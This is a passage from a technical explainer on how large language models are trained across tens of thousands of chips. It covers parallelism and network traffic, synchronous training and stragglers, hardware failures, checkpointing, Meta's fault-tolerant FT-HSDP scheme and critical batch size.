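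Meta also used sharding. With 128 chips to a replica, each chip was responsible for about 3.2 billion parameters. The master copies and optimiser state for these would have taken 38 GB, almost half of the chip's memory. Sharding spread them over the 128 replicas, so they took about 0.3 GB on each chip.

*WLB-LLM* (2025) treats the same nesting as standard practice, with pipelines inside each data-parallel replica and the finer divisions inside the pipelines. Engineers call data, pipeline and tensor parallelism together "3D", and "4D" when context parallelism is added, as in *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026). The numbers vary by model. A lecture by Narayanan shows Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B on 8 × 12 × 64 = 6,144 chips, with the same 41% utilisation as Llama 3. Expert parallelism need not multiply the chip count further, because Nvidia's software can regroup the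 same chips when a calculation moves from attention to the experts.

It is harder to say how much a good layout helps. Meta's engineers, writing in 2024 for the company's engineering conference, @Scale, credit their layout with almost three times as much useful arithmetic per chip as Llama 2 achieved. But Meta trained Llama 2 on Nvidia's older A100, which has less than a third of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the switch to the H100 could account for the whole gain.

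### What each division costs in traffic

The gradient exchange is the easiest to work out. If each chip holds 3.2 billion parameters and the gradients are 16-bit numbers, $G$ is about 6.3 GB. Each chip exchanges these with the 127 chips that hold the same slice of the model in the other replicas, so it sends

$$2 \times \frac{127}{128} \times 6.3\ \text{GB} \approx 12.6\ \text{GB}$$

per step. At 400 gigabits per second this takes about 0.25 seconds, or 4% of a six-second step. Meta's real traffic was about half as much again, since it summed the gradients as 32-bit numbers to limit rounding errors, but that doesn't change the picture.

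Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, roughly the speed of an ordinary home connection, the same exchange would take about 17 minutes. With more than 900,000 steps, the run would spend almost three decades exchanging gradients. Low-communication training methods reduce this time by letting replicas train for many steps between exchanges.

The table gives estimates of the rest of Llama 3's traffic, calculated in the same way from the model's dimensions and published layout. The estimates assume that chips process one sequence at a time and send 16-bit numbers. Meta's measured traffic would differ somewhat.

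| Division | Exchanges per step | Each chip sends, per step | Does the next calculation wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor (8 chips) | about 500 | about 240 GB | Yes, except where chunks overlap |
| Pipeline (16 stages) | 32 or more | 1 to 9 GB | Yes for that sequence, but others can fill the gap |
| Data (128 replicas) | 1 | about 13 GB | Only at the end of the step |

The tensor figure comes from 16,384 numbers per token and 8,192 tokens per sequence. At 2 bytes per number, that makes 268 MB per sequence, and an all-reduce among eight chips requires each chip to send 470 MB. The all-reduce happens four times in each of a chip's roughly eight layers, for each of 16 sequences.

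The traffic inside the layers is about 19 times as large as the gradient traffic. On the 400-gigabit network, it would take 4.7 of every six seconds. According to Si and colleagues, the links inside an H100 server are about eight times as fast as the network, which cuts this to 0.6 seconds.

Timing matters as much as volume. The gradients of the last layers are ready while the chip is still working backwards through the earlier ones, so most of the gradient exchange can happen during the backward pass. Hardly any tensor traffic can overlap with computation in this way. If two halves of a tensor group were 1,000 kilometres apart, light in optical fibre would take about 5 milliseconds to travel between them. Even with unlimited bandwidth, 500 exchanges per step would add at least 2.5 seconds to each step, unless the chips had other work to do while they waited. A single gradient exchange over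 the same distance could add as little as a few hundredths of a second.

### The links that carry it

Data centers have connections of several speeds, and developers send each kind of traffic over the slowest connection that is fast enough for it. The fastest connections link chips within one server or rack. Nvidia's version, NVLink, joined eight chips in the servers Meta used for Llama 3 and joins 72 in Nvidia's GB300 racks. Nvidia lists the NVLink bandwidth of each chip in a GB300 rack as 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions. Google's TPUs connect directly to neighbouring chips, forming networks of thousands of chips.

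Between racks, data travel over a network of switches and cables, usually InfiniBand, which comes from supercomputing, or a specially tuned form of Ethernet. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on Ethernet and the smaller ones on InfiniBand, and reports equivalent performance from both. In a GB300 system, each chip has 800 gigabits per second (0.1 terabytes per second) of bandwidth on this network, a ninth of what NVLink provides in one direction.

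According to Nvidia, tensor and expert traffic therefore stays inside the rack, and gradient traffic goes out over the network. In its own tests with DeepSeek-V3, going from 256 to 1,024 chips reduced performance per chip by only 1.5%, which suggests that the network is not a major obstacle at that size. Frontier runs, however, use many times more chips.

For clusters of more than 100,000 chips, Meta had to add a further grade, the links between buildings. Its network has racks at the bottom, groups of racks called AI zones above them, then whole buildings, and finally direct connections from each building to every other. All of this forms a single network, but it isn't equally fast everywhere. Si and colleagues compare latency, the delay before data arrive, with that between two chips in the same rack:

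| Where the two chips are | Latency relative to the same rack |
|---|---|
| Different racks, same zone | 7 times |
| Different zones, same building | 15 times |
| Different buildings | 30 times |

They attribute the increase mainly to the number of switches along the way and the length of the cables.

Bandwidth also falls as data move up the network, because Meta doesn't build enough capacity for every chip to send at full speed to another zone at once. In the Llama 3 cluster, the top layer could carry a seventh of what the chips below it could send. In the newer network, it can carry about 36% (a ratio of 1 to 2.8), and the links between buildings have the same ratio. Bandwidth between two buildings is therefore no lower than between two zones in one building, but latency is twice as high. A developer can add bandwidth by laying more fibre, but this doesn't remove the delay caused by distance.

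Meta fits the training job to this layout. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), another Meta paper, explains that all the chips of a replica sit in the same zone, or at least in the same building. Each replica has about 4,000 chips and uses the whole range of methods internally, including sharding. Replicas exchange only gradients, through an all-reduce, so this is the only traffic that crosses between buildings. A normal step took about 20 seconds, compared with six for Llama 3, which leaves more time for the all-reduce.

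At the largest scale Meta has described, the part of a run that has to sit together is a few thousand chips, and groups of eight or more within it have to share a server or rack. The gradient exchange is what ties 100,000 chips to one site, although it carries the least data and tolerates the most delay of the links between them. It still happens at every step, and the buildings in Meta's design are close to each other, so this evidence falls well short of showing that the replicas could be in different cities.

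### Making 100,000 chips talk

A network like this needs software that can handle its long and uneven connections. Most developers with Nvidia chips use NCCL, a free Nvidia library that carries out all-reduces and similar exchanges. Meta found NCCL inadequate at the scale of Llama 4 and wrote its own version, NCCLX, which Si and colleagues' paper describes.

NCCL normally copies outgoing data into a holding area on the sending chip, and the receiving chip copies it out of a holding area of its own. This copying occupies arithmetic units that could be training the model. It also splits the data into small chunks, of 128 to 512 KB in Meta's pipeline traffic. On a high-latency link, this leaves the line empty much of the time while the sender waits for clearance to send the next chunk. NCCLX moves data directly from one chip's working memory to another's.

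At first this caused a new problem, because chips that send whole messages at once can flood the switches. Meta's engineers so capped the amount of data in transit on each connection, with a higher cap for longer distances. Together with other changes to the network, this cut the backlog in the switches to about a tenth of its level during Llama 3's training.

Compared with NCCL, Si and colleagues measured these gains:

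- Training steps for Llama 4 models became up to 12% shorter.
- Messages of the size that pipelines use travelled 1.09 to 2.7 times as fast.
- When a finished Llama 4 model ran on several servers, it produced its output with 15% to 80% less delay.
- Starting a job on 96,000 chips became up to 11 times as fast.

Meta made all these measurements itself, and "up to" means the best case. A 12% saving would still cut about a week from a two-month run. The gain is modest for such a thorough rewrite, probably because the layout already sends most of the gradient traffic while the chips are calculating and keeps the most urgent traffic off the network.

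The gain at start-up is much larger. The chips must be connected to one another before training can begin, and in NCCL the time for parts of this process grows with the square of the number of chips. Start-up takes tens of seconds below a thousand chips, but took more than four minutes at 96,000. This delay matters because hardware faults on a cluster of this size force the job to restart many times a day.

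## Why do the chips wait for each other, and what happens when one fails?

Most large runs are synchronous, so no replica begins the next step until all of them have combined their gradients. One failed chip can therefore stop all the others. Synchronous training is partly a choice, since developers in the early 2010s often trained large networks without making replicas wait for each other. Their reasons for abandoning that approach help show how much of today's waiting is necessary.

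### Training without waiting

*Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012), by Dean and colleagues at Google, describes DistBelief, software for training networks with billions of parameters on tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores. One of its algorithms, Downpour SGD, was asynchronous. A group of machines called parameter servers stored the model's parameters. Each worker fetched the current parameters, computed a gradient on its own small batch of data and sent it to the servers, which applied it immediately. Workers didn't wait for one another, so a slow worker didn't delay the rest.

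The drawback is that a gradient can be out of date by the time it arrives. For example, a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and a loss of $\theta^2/2$ has its lowest loss at $\theta = 0$, and its gradient at any point is $\theta$. Each update subtracts 0.6 times the gradient. Chips A and B both fetch $\theta = 10$ and compute a gradient of 10.

- A's gradient arrives first, and $\theta$ becomes $10 - 6 = 4$.
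- B's gradient arrives next. It is still 10, although the gradient at 4 is only 4. The update takes $\theta$ to $4 - 6 = -2$, past the best value. A fresh gradient would have taken it to 1.6.

In synchronous training, the chips would have averaged their two gradients, made one update to 4, and both started again from there.

Engineers call B's gradient stale, and measure staleness by how many updates other workers have made since the worker read the parameters. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, measured it on 40 machines training an image classifier. In the lowest layer, gradients were 39 updates old on average, about what you'd expect if each of the other 39 machines made one update in the meantime. In the top layer, the average was 14.5. Gradients are stalest in the lowest layer because a worker reads that layer's parameters first, at the start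 of the forward pass, and computes its gradient last, at the end of the backward pass.

To test the effect of staleness, Chen and colleagues used old gradients to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Its error rate rose from 0.36% with fresh gradients to 0.47% at an average staleness of 20 updates and 0.79% at 50. These figures understate the harm, because the researchers picked the best results after adjusting the training to cope with staleness. Beyond about 15 updates training became unstable, and they had to introduce the staleness gradually, lower the step size and sometimes start again from new random parameters.

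### The return to synchronous training

At the time, many engineers thought synchronous training impractical because machines would spend too much time waiting. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested this on an image classifier called Inception. The synchronous version was about half a percentage point more accurate than the asynchronous one on a similar number of machines. It took three hours longer than the asynchronous version on 53 machines, but finished six hours sooner on 106 and 18 hours sooner on 212. In the two larger runs, it needed fewer steps, and each step took about as long as an asynchronous one or less.

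On a second model, an image generator, asynchronous training did worse than a single machine, and worse still as the number of workers rose from 8 to 16.

These were image models, tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers don't carry over to language models. But staleness still grows with the number of workers. If Llama 3's 128 replicas had each updated the parameters independently, a typical gradient would have been about 127 updates old. A smaller step size would have reduced the effect but slowed training.

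Synchronous training is also easier to reproduce and debug. In an asynchronous run, the result depends on the order in which gradients arrive, which varies from run to run. In a synchronous run, the parameters and the batch determine the update, apart from small rounding differences. In their paper on training with 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues at Meta describe using this to find faulty hardware. They run the same training steps on many servers and look for any whose checkpoint differs from the rest. For the results to match exactly, they first have to switch off several optimisations that increase speed but make results less repeatable.

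The mathematics requires layers and steps to run in order, but it doesn't require all replicas to hold identical parameters at every moment. Developers prefer exact agreement because it gives reliable results and they understand it well. Some reinforcement learning systems already do without it, and newer methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo loosen it in pretraining.

Some methods compromise between the two approaches. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, describes a "stale synchronous" method in which fast workers can run ahead of slow ones by up to a fixed number of steps before having to wait.

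### The price of waiting

A synchronous step takes as long as its slowest participant. If each chip is late with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the probability that all $N$ chips are on time is

$$(1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at 1 in 100,000, a step is on time 85% of the time on 16,384 chips and 37% of the time on 100,000 chips. If a late chip adds one second to a six-second step, the smaller run loses about 2.5% of its speed and the larger one about 10%, even though the chips are equally reliable.

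Chen and colleagues measured how long slow machines, which engineers call stragglers, delayed training on 100 machines. In 80% of steps, the 98th gradient arrived within two seconds, but the last one arrived that quickly in only 30%. The longest wait for a full set was 310 seconds. To reduce these delays, they added backup machines and started the next step without waiting for the slowest few. They estimated that 100 machines would finish training soonest if each step used the first 96 gradients and dropped the other four.

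This remedy works poorly for language models. Each of Chen and colleagues' workers could compute a complete gradient alone, so the servers lost little by ignoring a slow one. In Llama 3's layout, a complete gradient came from 128 chips, each holding a different part of the model. If one was slow, the other 127 couldn't finish without it, and a spare would have to be another complete set of 128. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) similarly argues that backup workers rely on infrequent synchronisation and would use too many resources in large language model jobs.

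The same study estimated that stragglers slowed 42.5% of training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, by at least 10%. Slow computation was a more common cause than slow communication, so a better network would solve only part of the problem.

Finding a straggler among tens of thousands of chips is hard because one slow chip makes them all look slow. Salpekar and colleagues compare how long each chip spends exchanging data. The straggler is usually the chip that spends the least time, because it reaches the exchange last, when the others are ready, and doesn't have to wait.

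Chips working in step can also strain the power grid. When all the chips in Llama 3's cluster paused or resumed together, the site's power use could fall or rise by tens of megawatts at once.

### How often something breaks

A stopped chip does far more harm than a slow one. If chips fail independently, the average time between failures for a whole cluster is

$$T_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{T_{\text{chip}}}{N}$$

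where $T_{\text{chip}}$ is the average time between failures for one chip, including its share of the server, cables and software around it.

Over 54 days of Llama 3's pretraining on 16,384 chips, Meta's engineers logged 419 unexpected interruptions, along with 47 planned ones for things like maintenance. The run was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours even though each chip was quite reliable. That rate corresponds to a $T_{\text{chip}}$ of about 50,000 hours, or almost six years.

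Even so, the Llama 3 run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, a share Meta calls effective training time and others call goodput. Automated systems handled all but three of the interruptions. The run's 41% utilisation applies only while training is under way, so with 90% goodput it got about 37% of its chips' theoretical peak.

The formula fits real clusters well. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) studied 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100 chips in total. For jobs on more than 32 chips, and up to about 4,000, the time between failures shrank in proportion to the number of chips. On the larger cluster, hardware failures hit only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs used 18.7% of all chip time, because failures mostly strike large jobs.

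The formula doesn't give the failure rate, which varies a great deal. Kokolis and colleagues found an average of 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day on one cluster and 2.34 on the other, though both had the same basic design. On the first cluster, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5. A driver bug, a handful of servers with bad network links, and a new health check that revealed previously uncounted faults all raised the average at different times.

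Salpekar and colleagues give figures for a later run on about 32,000 chips, the number Meta used for Behemoth. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3. This works out at one every 2.6 hours, not much more often than Llama 3's despite twice as many chips, and effective training time was 95% to 97%. The causes had changed as well:

| Cause | Share for Llama 3 (16,384 chips) | Share for the later run (about 32,000 chips) |
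|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip, other than its memory | 35% | 7% |
| The chip's high-bandwidth memory | 17% | 23% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | not listed | 18% |
| Communication timeouts | 2% | 9% |
| Software bugs | 13% | 7% |
| Network switches and cables | 8% | 5% |
| Silent data corruption and numerical errors | 1% | 5% |

The shares come from the counts in each log, and the categories may not match exactly. Salpekar and colleagues credit the fall in chip faults to work on particular faults and to removing suspicious chips quickly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library*, report that network links were the most common source of failure in another cluster over ten months of 2025. Several of them work for Infrawaves, which builds and runs such clusters.

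Logs like these also depend on correct diagnosis, which is difficult. A timeout means that an exchange of data didn't finish within several minutes. Kokolis and colleagues explain that the chip that reports it may be working properly, and the problem may be another chip that never joined the exchange because it was still stuck loading data. The larger share of timeouts in the second log could therefore include faults that belong in other rows.

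### Errors that nobody sees

Some faulty chips keep running and produce wrong numbers without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), it usually comes from hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after long use.

In synchronous training, a faulty chip's errors spread because the all-reduce adds its gradient to those of the other chips. If the bad value is "not a number" (a computer's marker for an invalid result), every sum that includes it is also invalid, and the run breaks at once. Subtler errors can do more lasting harm. The same study found that the loss can stay close to normal while the parameters drift from the values healthy hardware would have produced.

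During Meta's 32,000-chip run, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, and Salpekar and colleagues traced all of them to seven servers. Some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

Researchers have begun to look for defences that need less computation. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested a method that detects suspicious updates and recomputes the latest step when it finds one. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, studied where errors do the most harm. In the forward pass, this was the part that decides which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one. Protecting the weak points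 added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time, which would be one to four days on a two-month run. Both groups tested only small models, with at most about 1.3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well either method would work on a frontier run.

### Saving and restarting

The standard defence against failures is the checkpoint, the saved copy of the parameters and optimiser state described earlier. After a failure, the engineers replace the broken machine, load the latest checkpoint onto all the chips and repeat any steps since then. (Checkpoints also make it possible to pause a run on purpose.)

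How often should a developer save? Call the time needed to save $w$, the interval between saves $\Delta$, the time between failures $T$ and the restart time $u$. The share of time lost is roughly

$$\frac{w}{\Delta} + \frac{\Delta/2 + u}{T}$$

The first term is the time spent saving. In the second, each failure costs the restart plus, on average, half an interval of repeated work. Frequent saves raise the first term and lower the second. The best balance, a result that predates large language models by decades, is

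$$\Delta^* = \sqrt{2wT}$$

Kokolis and colleagues assumed that saving takes five minutes in their clusters. With a failure every three hours, as in Llama 3's case, the best interval between saves would then be about 43 minutes, and the run would lose 23% of its time, not counting restarts. If saving interrupted training for only ten seconds, the best interval would be eight minutes and the loss about 4%. Developers have therefore worked to make saving fast, for example by keeping copies in the servers' ordinary memory instead of sending them to remote storage.

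Once checkpoints are quick to save, other parts of recovery take up most of the time. *SCOUT* (2026) divides recovery into checkpointing, diagnosis and restart, and argues that diagnosis becomes the bottleneck when checkpoints are frequently copied to memory. Restarting doesn't help if the faulty machine is still in the job. Kokolis and colleagues saw one job on 1,024 chips fail and restart 35 times, pushing hundreds of smaller jobs off the cluster.

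Meta's diagnostic tool starts from the data exchange that is blocking the job and traces which chips are waiting for which others, until it reaches one that isn't waiting for any other. Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool by causing about 1,500 failures on jobs of a few hundred chips. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the rest. An analysis takes less than five seconds, even on 32,000 chips.

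The restart is harder to speed up. If the software hands back all its machines and requests a new set, finding the new ones can take up to five minutes. Keeping spare machines on standby cuts most of this delay. The chips must then reconnect to one another, which took 17 seconds on 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds on 98,000, even with Meta's own communication software. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to prepare the data and compile parts of the program.

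Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to recover. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to recover from each. If each recovery took the full 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would go into training. The share would be even lower after counting the steps that the chips would have to repeat after loading the checkpoint.

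### Where do the 18 minutes come from?

The estimate of 18 minutes is shorter than the failure rate on 32,000 chips would imply. That rate was 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. A cluster of 98,304 chips, the size Meta tested, has 12,288 servers, so at the same rate it would have about 28 interruptions a day, or one every 51 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the 18-minute figure to "our production data" and to estimates from their studies, but they don't explain the difference.

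The older failure rate from Kokolis and colleagues may be the source. At 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 98,304 chips would have a failure every 18.0 minutes. Neither paper makes this calculation, so the match could be a coincidence. If that rate is the source, the 44% combines a recovery time measured on new H100s with a failure rate from a research cluster of older A100s.

A failure every 18 minutes would still be a reasonable estimate, because failure rates vary over the life of a cluster and a new site with 100,000 chips could easily have frequent failures for a few months. But the 51-minute figure comes from a real pretraining run on a third as many chips, so it is a better guide to a cluster that its operators have had time to debug. With a failure every 51 minutes and 10 minutes of recovery, ordinary synchronous training would be effective about 80% of the time,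 much more than with a failure every 18 minutes.

### Training on without the broken part

In Meta's alternative, which Salpekar and colleagues call FT-HSDP, a failure stops only one replica for long. The full-scale test used 12 replicas of 8,192 chips each, about twice the replica size mentioned earlier, spread over four buildings. When a chip fails, the following happens:

1. The other replicas detect the failure when the gradient exchange has made no progress for 60 seconds.
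2. Some chips may have finished the exchange before the failure and others not. Each surviving replica checks all its own chips. If they all have the complete gradient, the replica makes its update and moves on. Otherwise it discards the gradients and tries the step again.
3. The surviving replicas set up the gradient exchange without the failed one and continue training.
4. In the meantime, the system finds a replacement for the broken machine and restarts the failed replica.
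5. When the replica is ready, it rejoins. Suppose the others are about to train step 100. While they do so, it copies the parameters and optimiser state as they stood after step 99 directly from the healthy chips. At the end of the step, it contributes a gradient of zero. The all-reduce then gives every replica the same total, so they all make the same update and begin step 101 together.

The last stage works because the sum of the other replicas' gradients contains everything a replica needs for the update. Unlike a database, which has to process the transactions it missed to catch up, the replica doesn't have to repeat the others' work.

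Standard communication software fixes the members of a group at the start, so it can't do this. Meta's engineers wrote a new version of the all-reduce in which the server's ordinary processor keeps track of which members are taking part while the AI chips move the data. In tests it was about as fast as Nvidia's version.

The number of replicas is a compromise. With 12, a failure takes a twelfth of the chips out of action. More, smaller replicas would mean fewer chips stop at each failure, but each replica has to hold the whole training state, so its chips would have less memory to spare. Meta has settled on 10 to 20.

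On Salpekar and colleagues' figures, each 18-minute cycle has 8 minutes of normal training, 3 minutes in which everything stops and 7 minutes with 11 replicas instead of 12. Effective training time is therefore

$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

(The formula printed in the paper has 11/18 where it needs 11/12, but the result is correct.)

The three-minute stop is partly a projection. In Meta's one test on 98,000 chips, training stopped for about three minutes when the engineers killed a replica and for about another 100 seconds when it came back. With those longer times, the formula gives about 71%. Two problems each added 45 seconds to the first stop: a software bug, and a mechanism that smooths out sudden changes in power use, which switched on when all the chips stopped at once. The engineers fixed the bug and worked around the other problem, but had not been able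 to repeat the test because 100,000 chips are rarely free.

How much the scheme helps depends on the failure rate. The table applies the same method to three failure rates from Meta's clusters, assuming a 10-minute recovery and a three-minute stop for each.

| Source of the failure rate | Time between failures on 98,304 chips | Effective time, ordinary recovery | Effective time, FT-HSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
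| Older research cluster | 18 min | 44% | 80% |
| Llama 3 | 31 min | 68% | 88% |
| Run on about 32,000 chips | 51 min | 80% | 93% |

The scheme nearly doubles the cluster's output at the highest rate and adds about a sixth at the lowest, which is still the output of thousands of chips. Failures don't make a run on 100,000 chips impossible in either case.

### Does a missing replica harm the model?

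Under FT-HSDP, the healthy replicas are still identical after every step. But the amount of data in each update varies, since a step with 11 replicas uses a smaller batch than one with 12. That could affect the finished model, and the full-scale test was too short to show whether it does.

Salpekar and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on 256 chips. Each was a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. After the first 200 billion tokens, they began removing replicas. In the harshest setting, they removed three at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The loss fluctuated during these periods and then returned to the level of an undisturbed run, as did the scores on tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text. Reducing the step size in proportion to the square root of the number of healthy replicas made the fluctuations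 smaller.

This is reassuring, but the gap between 256 chips and 98,000 is large, and the model in the full-scale test had several trillion parameters. The engineers admit the extrapolation is open to question, but argue that hardly anyone can afford to compare several runs at full scale, so developers routinely use small models to settle such questions.

Google takes the same approach as Meta. In a report on its Gemini models, quoted by Salpekar and colleagues, Google says that training continues automatically on fewer chips after a local failure. It hasn't published the details.

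### Other ways to survive failures

Some faults don't require a replacement machine. When a network link drops out, the fix may be as simple as pushing a plug back in, but with Nvidia's standard software the whole job can crash while it waits. Zhang and colleagues' library instead sends the data over a backup link and resumes the transfer where it broke off. They estimate from production data that this saves nearly 90% of the chip time such failures would otherwise waste. They have installed it on clusters of up to 24,000 chips.

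*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) addresses a broader class of interruptions, after which the same hardware can continue without a repair or reset. Even then, ordinary recovery systems reload a checkpoint and rebuild everything. Leto keeps the training state outside the training program, so the state survives if the program crashes. On clusters of 6 and 72 chips, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint system. In a simulation of a 131,072-chip cluster, over 95% of the time was productive.

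A third approach is to do some of the work more than once. In plain replication, two or more groups of chips process the same data, so losing one group does no harm, but two copies take twice the computation. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that needs less computation. Each group holds one replica of the model and receives its own portion of the batch, along with a list of other groups' portions as a reserve. While all the groups are working, each processes only its own portion. When one fails, another group with the missing portion on its list processes that as well, and the software reorders the lists so that the remaining groups can cover the whole batch in as few rounds as possible.

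The gradient is the same as it would have been without the failure, so SPARe avoids the question that Meta had to test on 256 chips. But if even one group is missing, another has to do a second round of work while the rest wait, so each step takes about twice as long until the next full restart. Lee and colleagues calculate that the method needs two to three times the normal computation on average. But a run with 600 groups and 20 portions per list could survive an average of 426 failures between full restarts.

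Lee and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with 600,000 H100s, a failure every five minutes and an hour for each full restart. Training with checkpoints alone barely got past the first few steps. SPARe took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as a run without failures, which was 40% to 50% less time than the best version of plain replication. At that rate, a run that would take three months without failures would take seven to nine months.

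The SPARe simulations don't include Meta's scheme, FT-HSDP, which would be the more interesting comparison. By the figures above, FT-HSDP loses between 7% and 20% of training time at 100,000 chips, far less than a method that halves the speed of training after the first failure. SPARe could make sense only if failures come so fast that another replica drops out before the last one can rejoin, or if a developer insists on exactly the same updates as in a run without failures.

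## Why does a run last months, not days or years?

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 54 days and roughly 235,000 steps, or about 20 seconds per step. Since each step needs the result of the one before, a developer who wanted the same model in a week would have to take fewer steps or cut each one to about 2.6 seconds. Extra chips can help with both. They can process larger batches, so that the same text fits into fewer steps, or divide each batch more finely, so that each step takes less time. Both methods stop working at some point, which sets a minimum length for a run. The maximum depends more on economics, because a developer who trains for too long ends up with a model built on old chips and old methods.

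### Fewer steps through larger batches

The gradient of a batch estimates the direction that would lower the loss on all text of the relevant kind. Because each batch is only a sample of that text, a larger batch gives a better estimate, but with diminishing returns. An opinion poll similarly improves a lot when it goes from 10 people to 1,000, but hardly at all when it goes from one million to two million.

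*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains how batch size affects the number of training steps. When batches are small, their gradients are mostly noise. One step on two combined batches then achieves about as much as two separate steps, so doubling the batch size roughly halves the number of steps. When batches are very large, any two give nearly the same gradient, so combining them hardly reduces the number of steps.

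Suppose a developer wants to reach a certain level of performance. Let $S$ be the number of steps the run takes and $E$ the amount of data it processes. $S_{\min}$ is the fewest steps that could ever be enough, with unlimited batch size, and $E_{\min}$ is the least data, with very small batches. McCandlish and colleagues found that

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

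and they defined the critical batch size as

$$B_{\text{crit}} = \frac{E_{\min}}{S_{\min}}$$

Since $E$ is just the batch size $B$ times $S$, some rearranging gives

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. Increasing the batch size further quickly raises the amount of data needed but hardly reduces the number of steps.

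An imaginary model has an $E_{\min}$ of 10 trillion tokens and an $S_{\min}$ of 200,000 steps, so its $B_{\text{crit}}$ is 50 million tokens. Its developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, which keeps every step at 10 seconds.

| Batch (tokens) | Steps | Data (tokens) | Chips, relative | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 million | 1,000,000 | 12.5 trillion | 1 | 116 days |
| 50 million | 400,000 | 20 trillion | 4 | 46 days |
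| 200 million | 250,000 | 50 trillion | 16 | 29 days |
| 1 billion | 210,000 | 210 trillion | 80 | 24 days |

The first fourfold increase in chips saves 70 days and uses 60% more compute. The last increase, from 16 to 80, saves less than five days and uses more than four times as much compute. This run would take at least 23 days with any number of chips, unless the steps got shorter.

McCandlish and colleagues also proposed a statistic, the gradient noise scale, that predicts the critical batch size and takes little compute to measure. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Across tasks including image recognition, language modelling and video games, it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. The noise scale rose during training. As a model improves, its remaining errors become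 subtler, and it takes more data to tell which way to correct them.

OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) concluded that larger and larger batches would probably become useful as tasks grew more complex, which would remove one possible limit on the growth of AI systems. Batches have since grown from about 4 million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 63 million for DeepSeek-V3 and still more for DeepSeek-V4.

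### How fast does the critical batch size grow?

Kaplan and colleagues tied the critical batch size to the loss in 2020. More recent measurements point to the amount of training data instead. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of models of up to 3.3 billion parameters at Cerebras, a company that makes AI chips. For each batch size, they trained on several amounts of data, fitted a curve of loss against data, and read off how much data that batch size needed to reach a given loss. They found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the training data and doesn't depend on the size of the model:

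$$B_{\text{crit}} \propto D^{0.5}$$

An earlier group found an exponent of 0.47 with a different architecture, dataset and training schedule. The agreement makes the result more convincing, though frontier models are hundreds of times larger than any of the models tested.

If the square-root law holds, the minimum number of steps also grows as the square root of the data, because it equals $E_{\min}/B_{\text{crit}}$. A run with a hundred times the compute, divided between parameters and data in the Chinchilla proportions, has ten times the data and needs about three times as many steps. So larger batches slow the growth in the number of steps but don't stop it.

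In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took a different approach with OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open language models. They continued training from saved checkpoints in several short runs, each with a larger batch and a step size adjusted to match. After 2 billion tokens, they looked for the largest batch whose loss was no more than 0.01 worse than with smaller batches. This let them track the critical batch size through a run, and they found that it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens, in both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model.

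The finding suggests that developers can easily reduce the number of training steps by starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size rises. When Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size twice while training the 1-billion-parameter model, the run needed 43% fewer steps than the original and reached a slightly better loss.

The two papers agree that model size matters little, but it is less clear how the plateau fits with the square-root law. A longer run spends more of its time at the plateau, so the average critical size over the run goes up with data. But if the plateau is real, the average can't rise forever. Merrill and colleagues say they don't know whether their curve would produce the square-root law. They also found that the gradient noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, so the 2018 shortcut looks unreliable for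 language models even though the relation between steps and data has held up well. (The shortcut rests on assumptions about the optimiser that don't fit Adam.)

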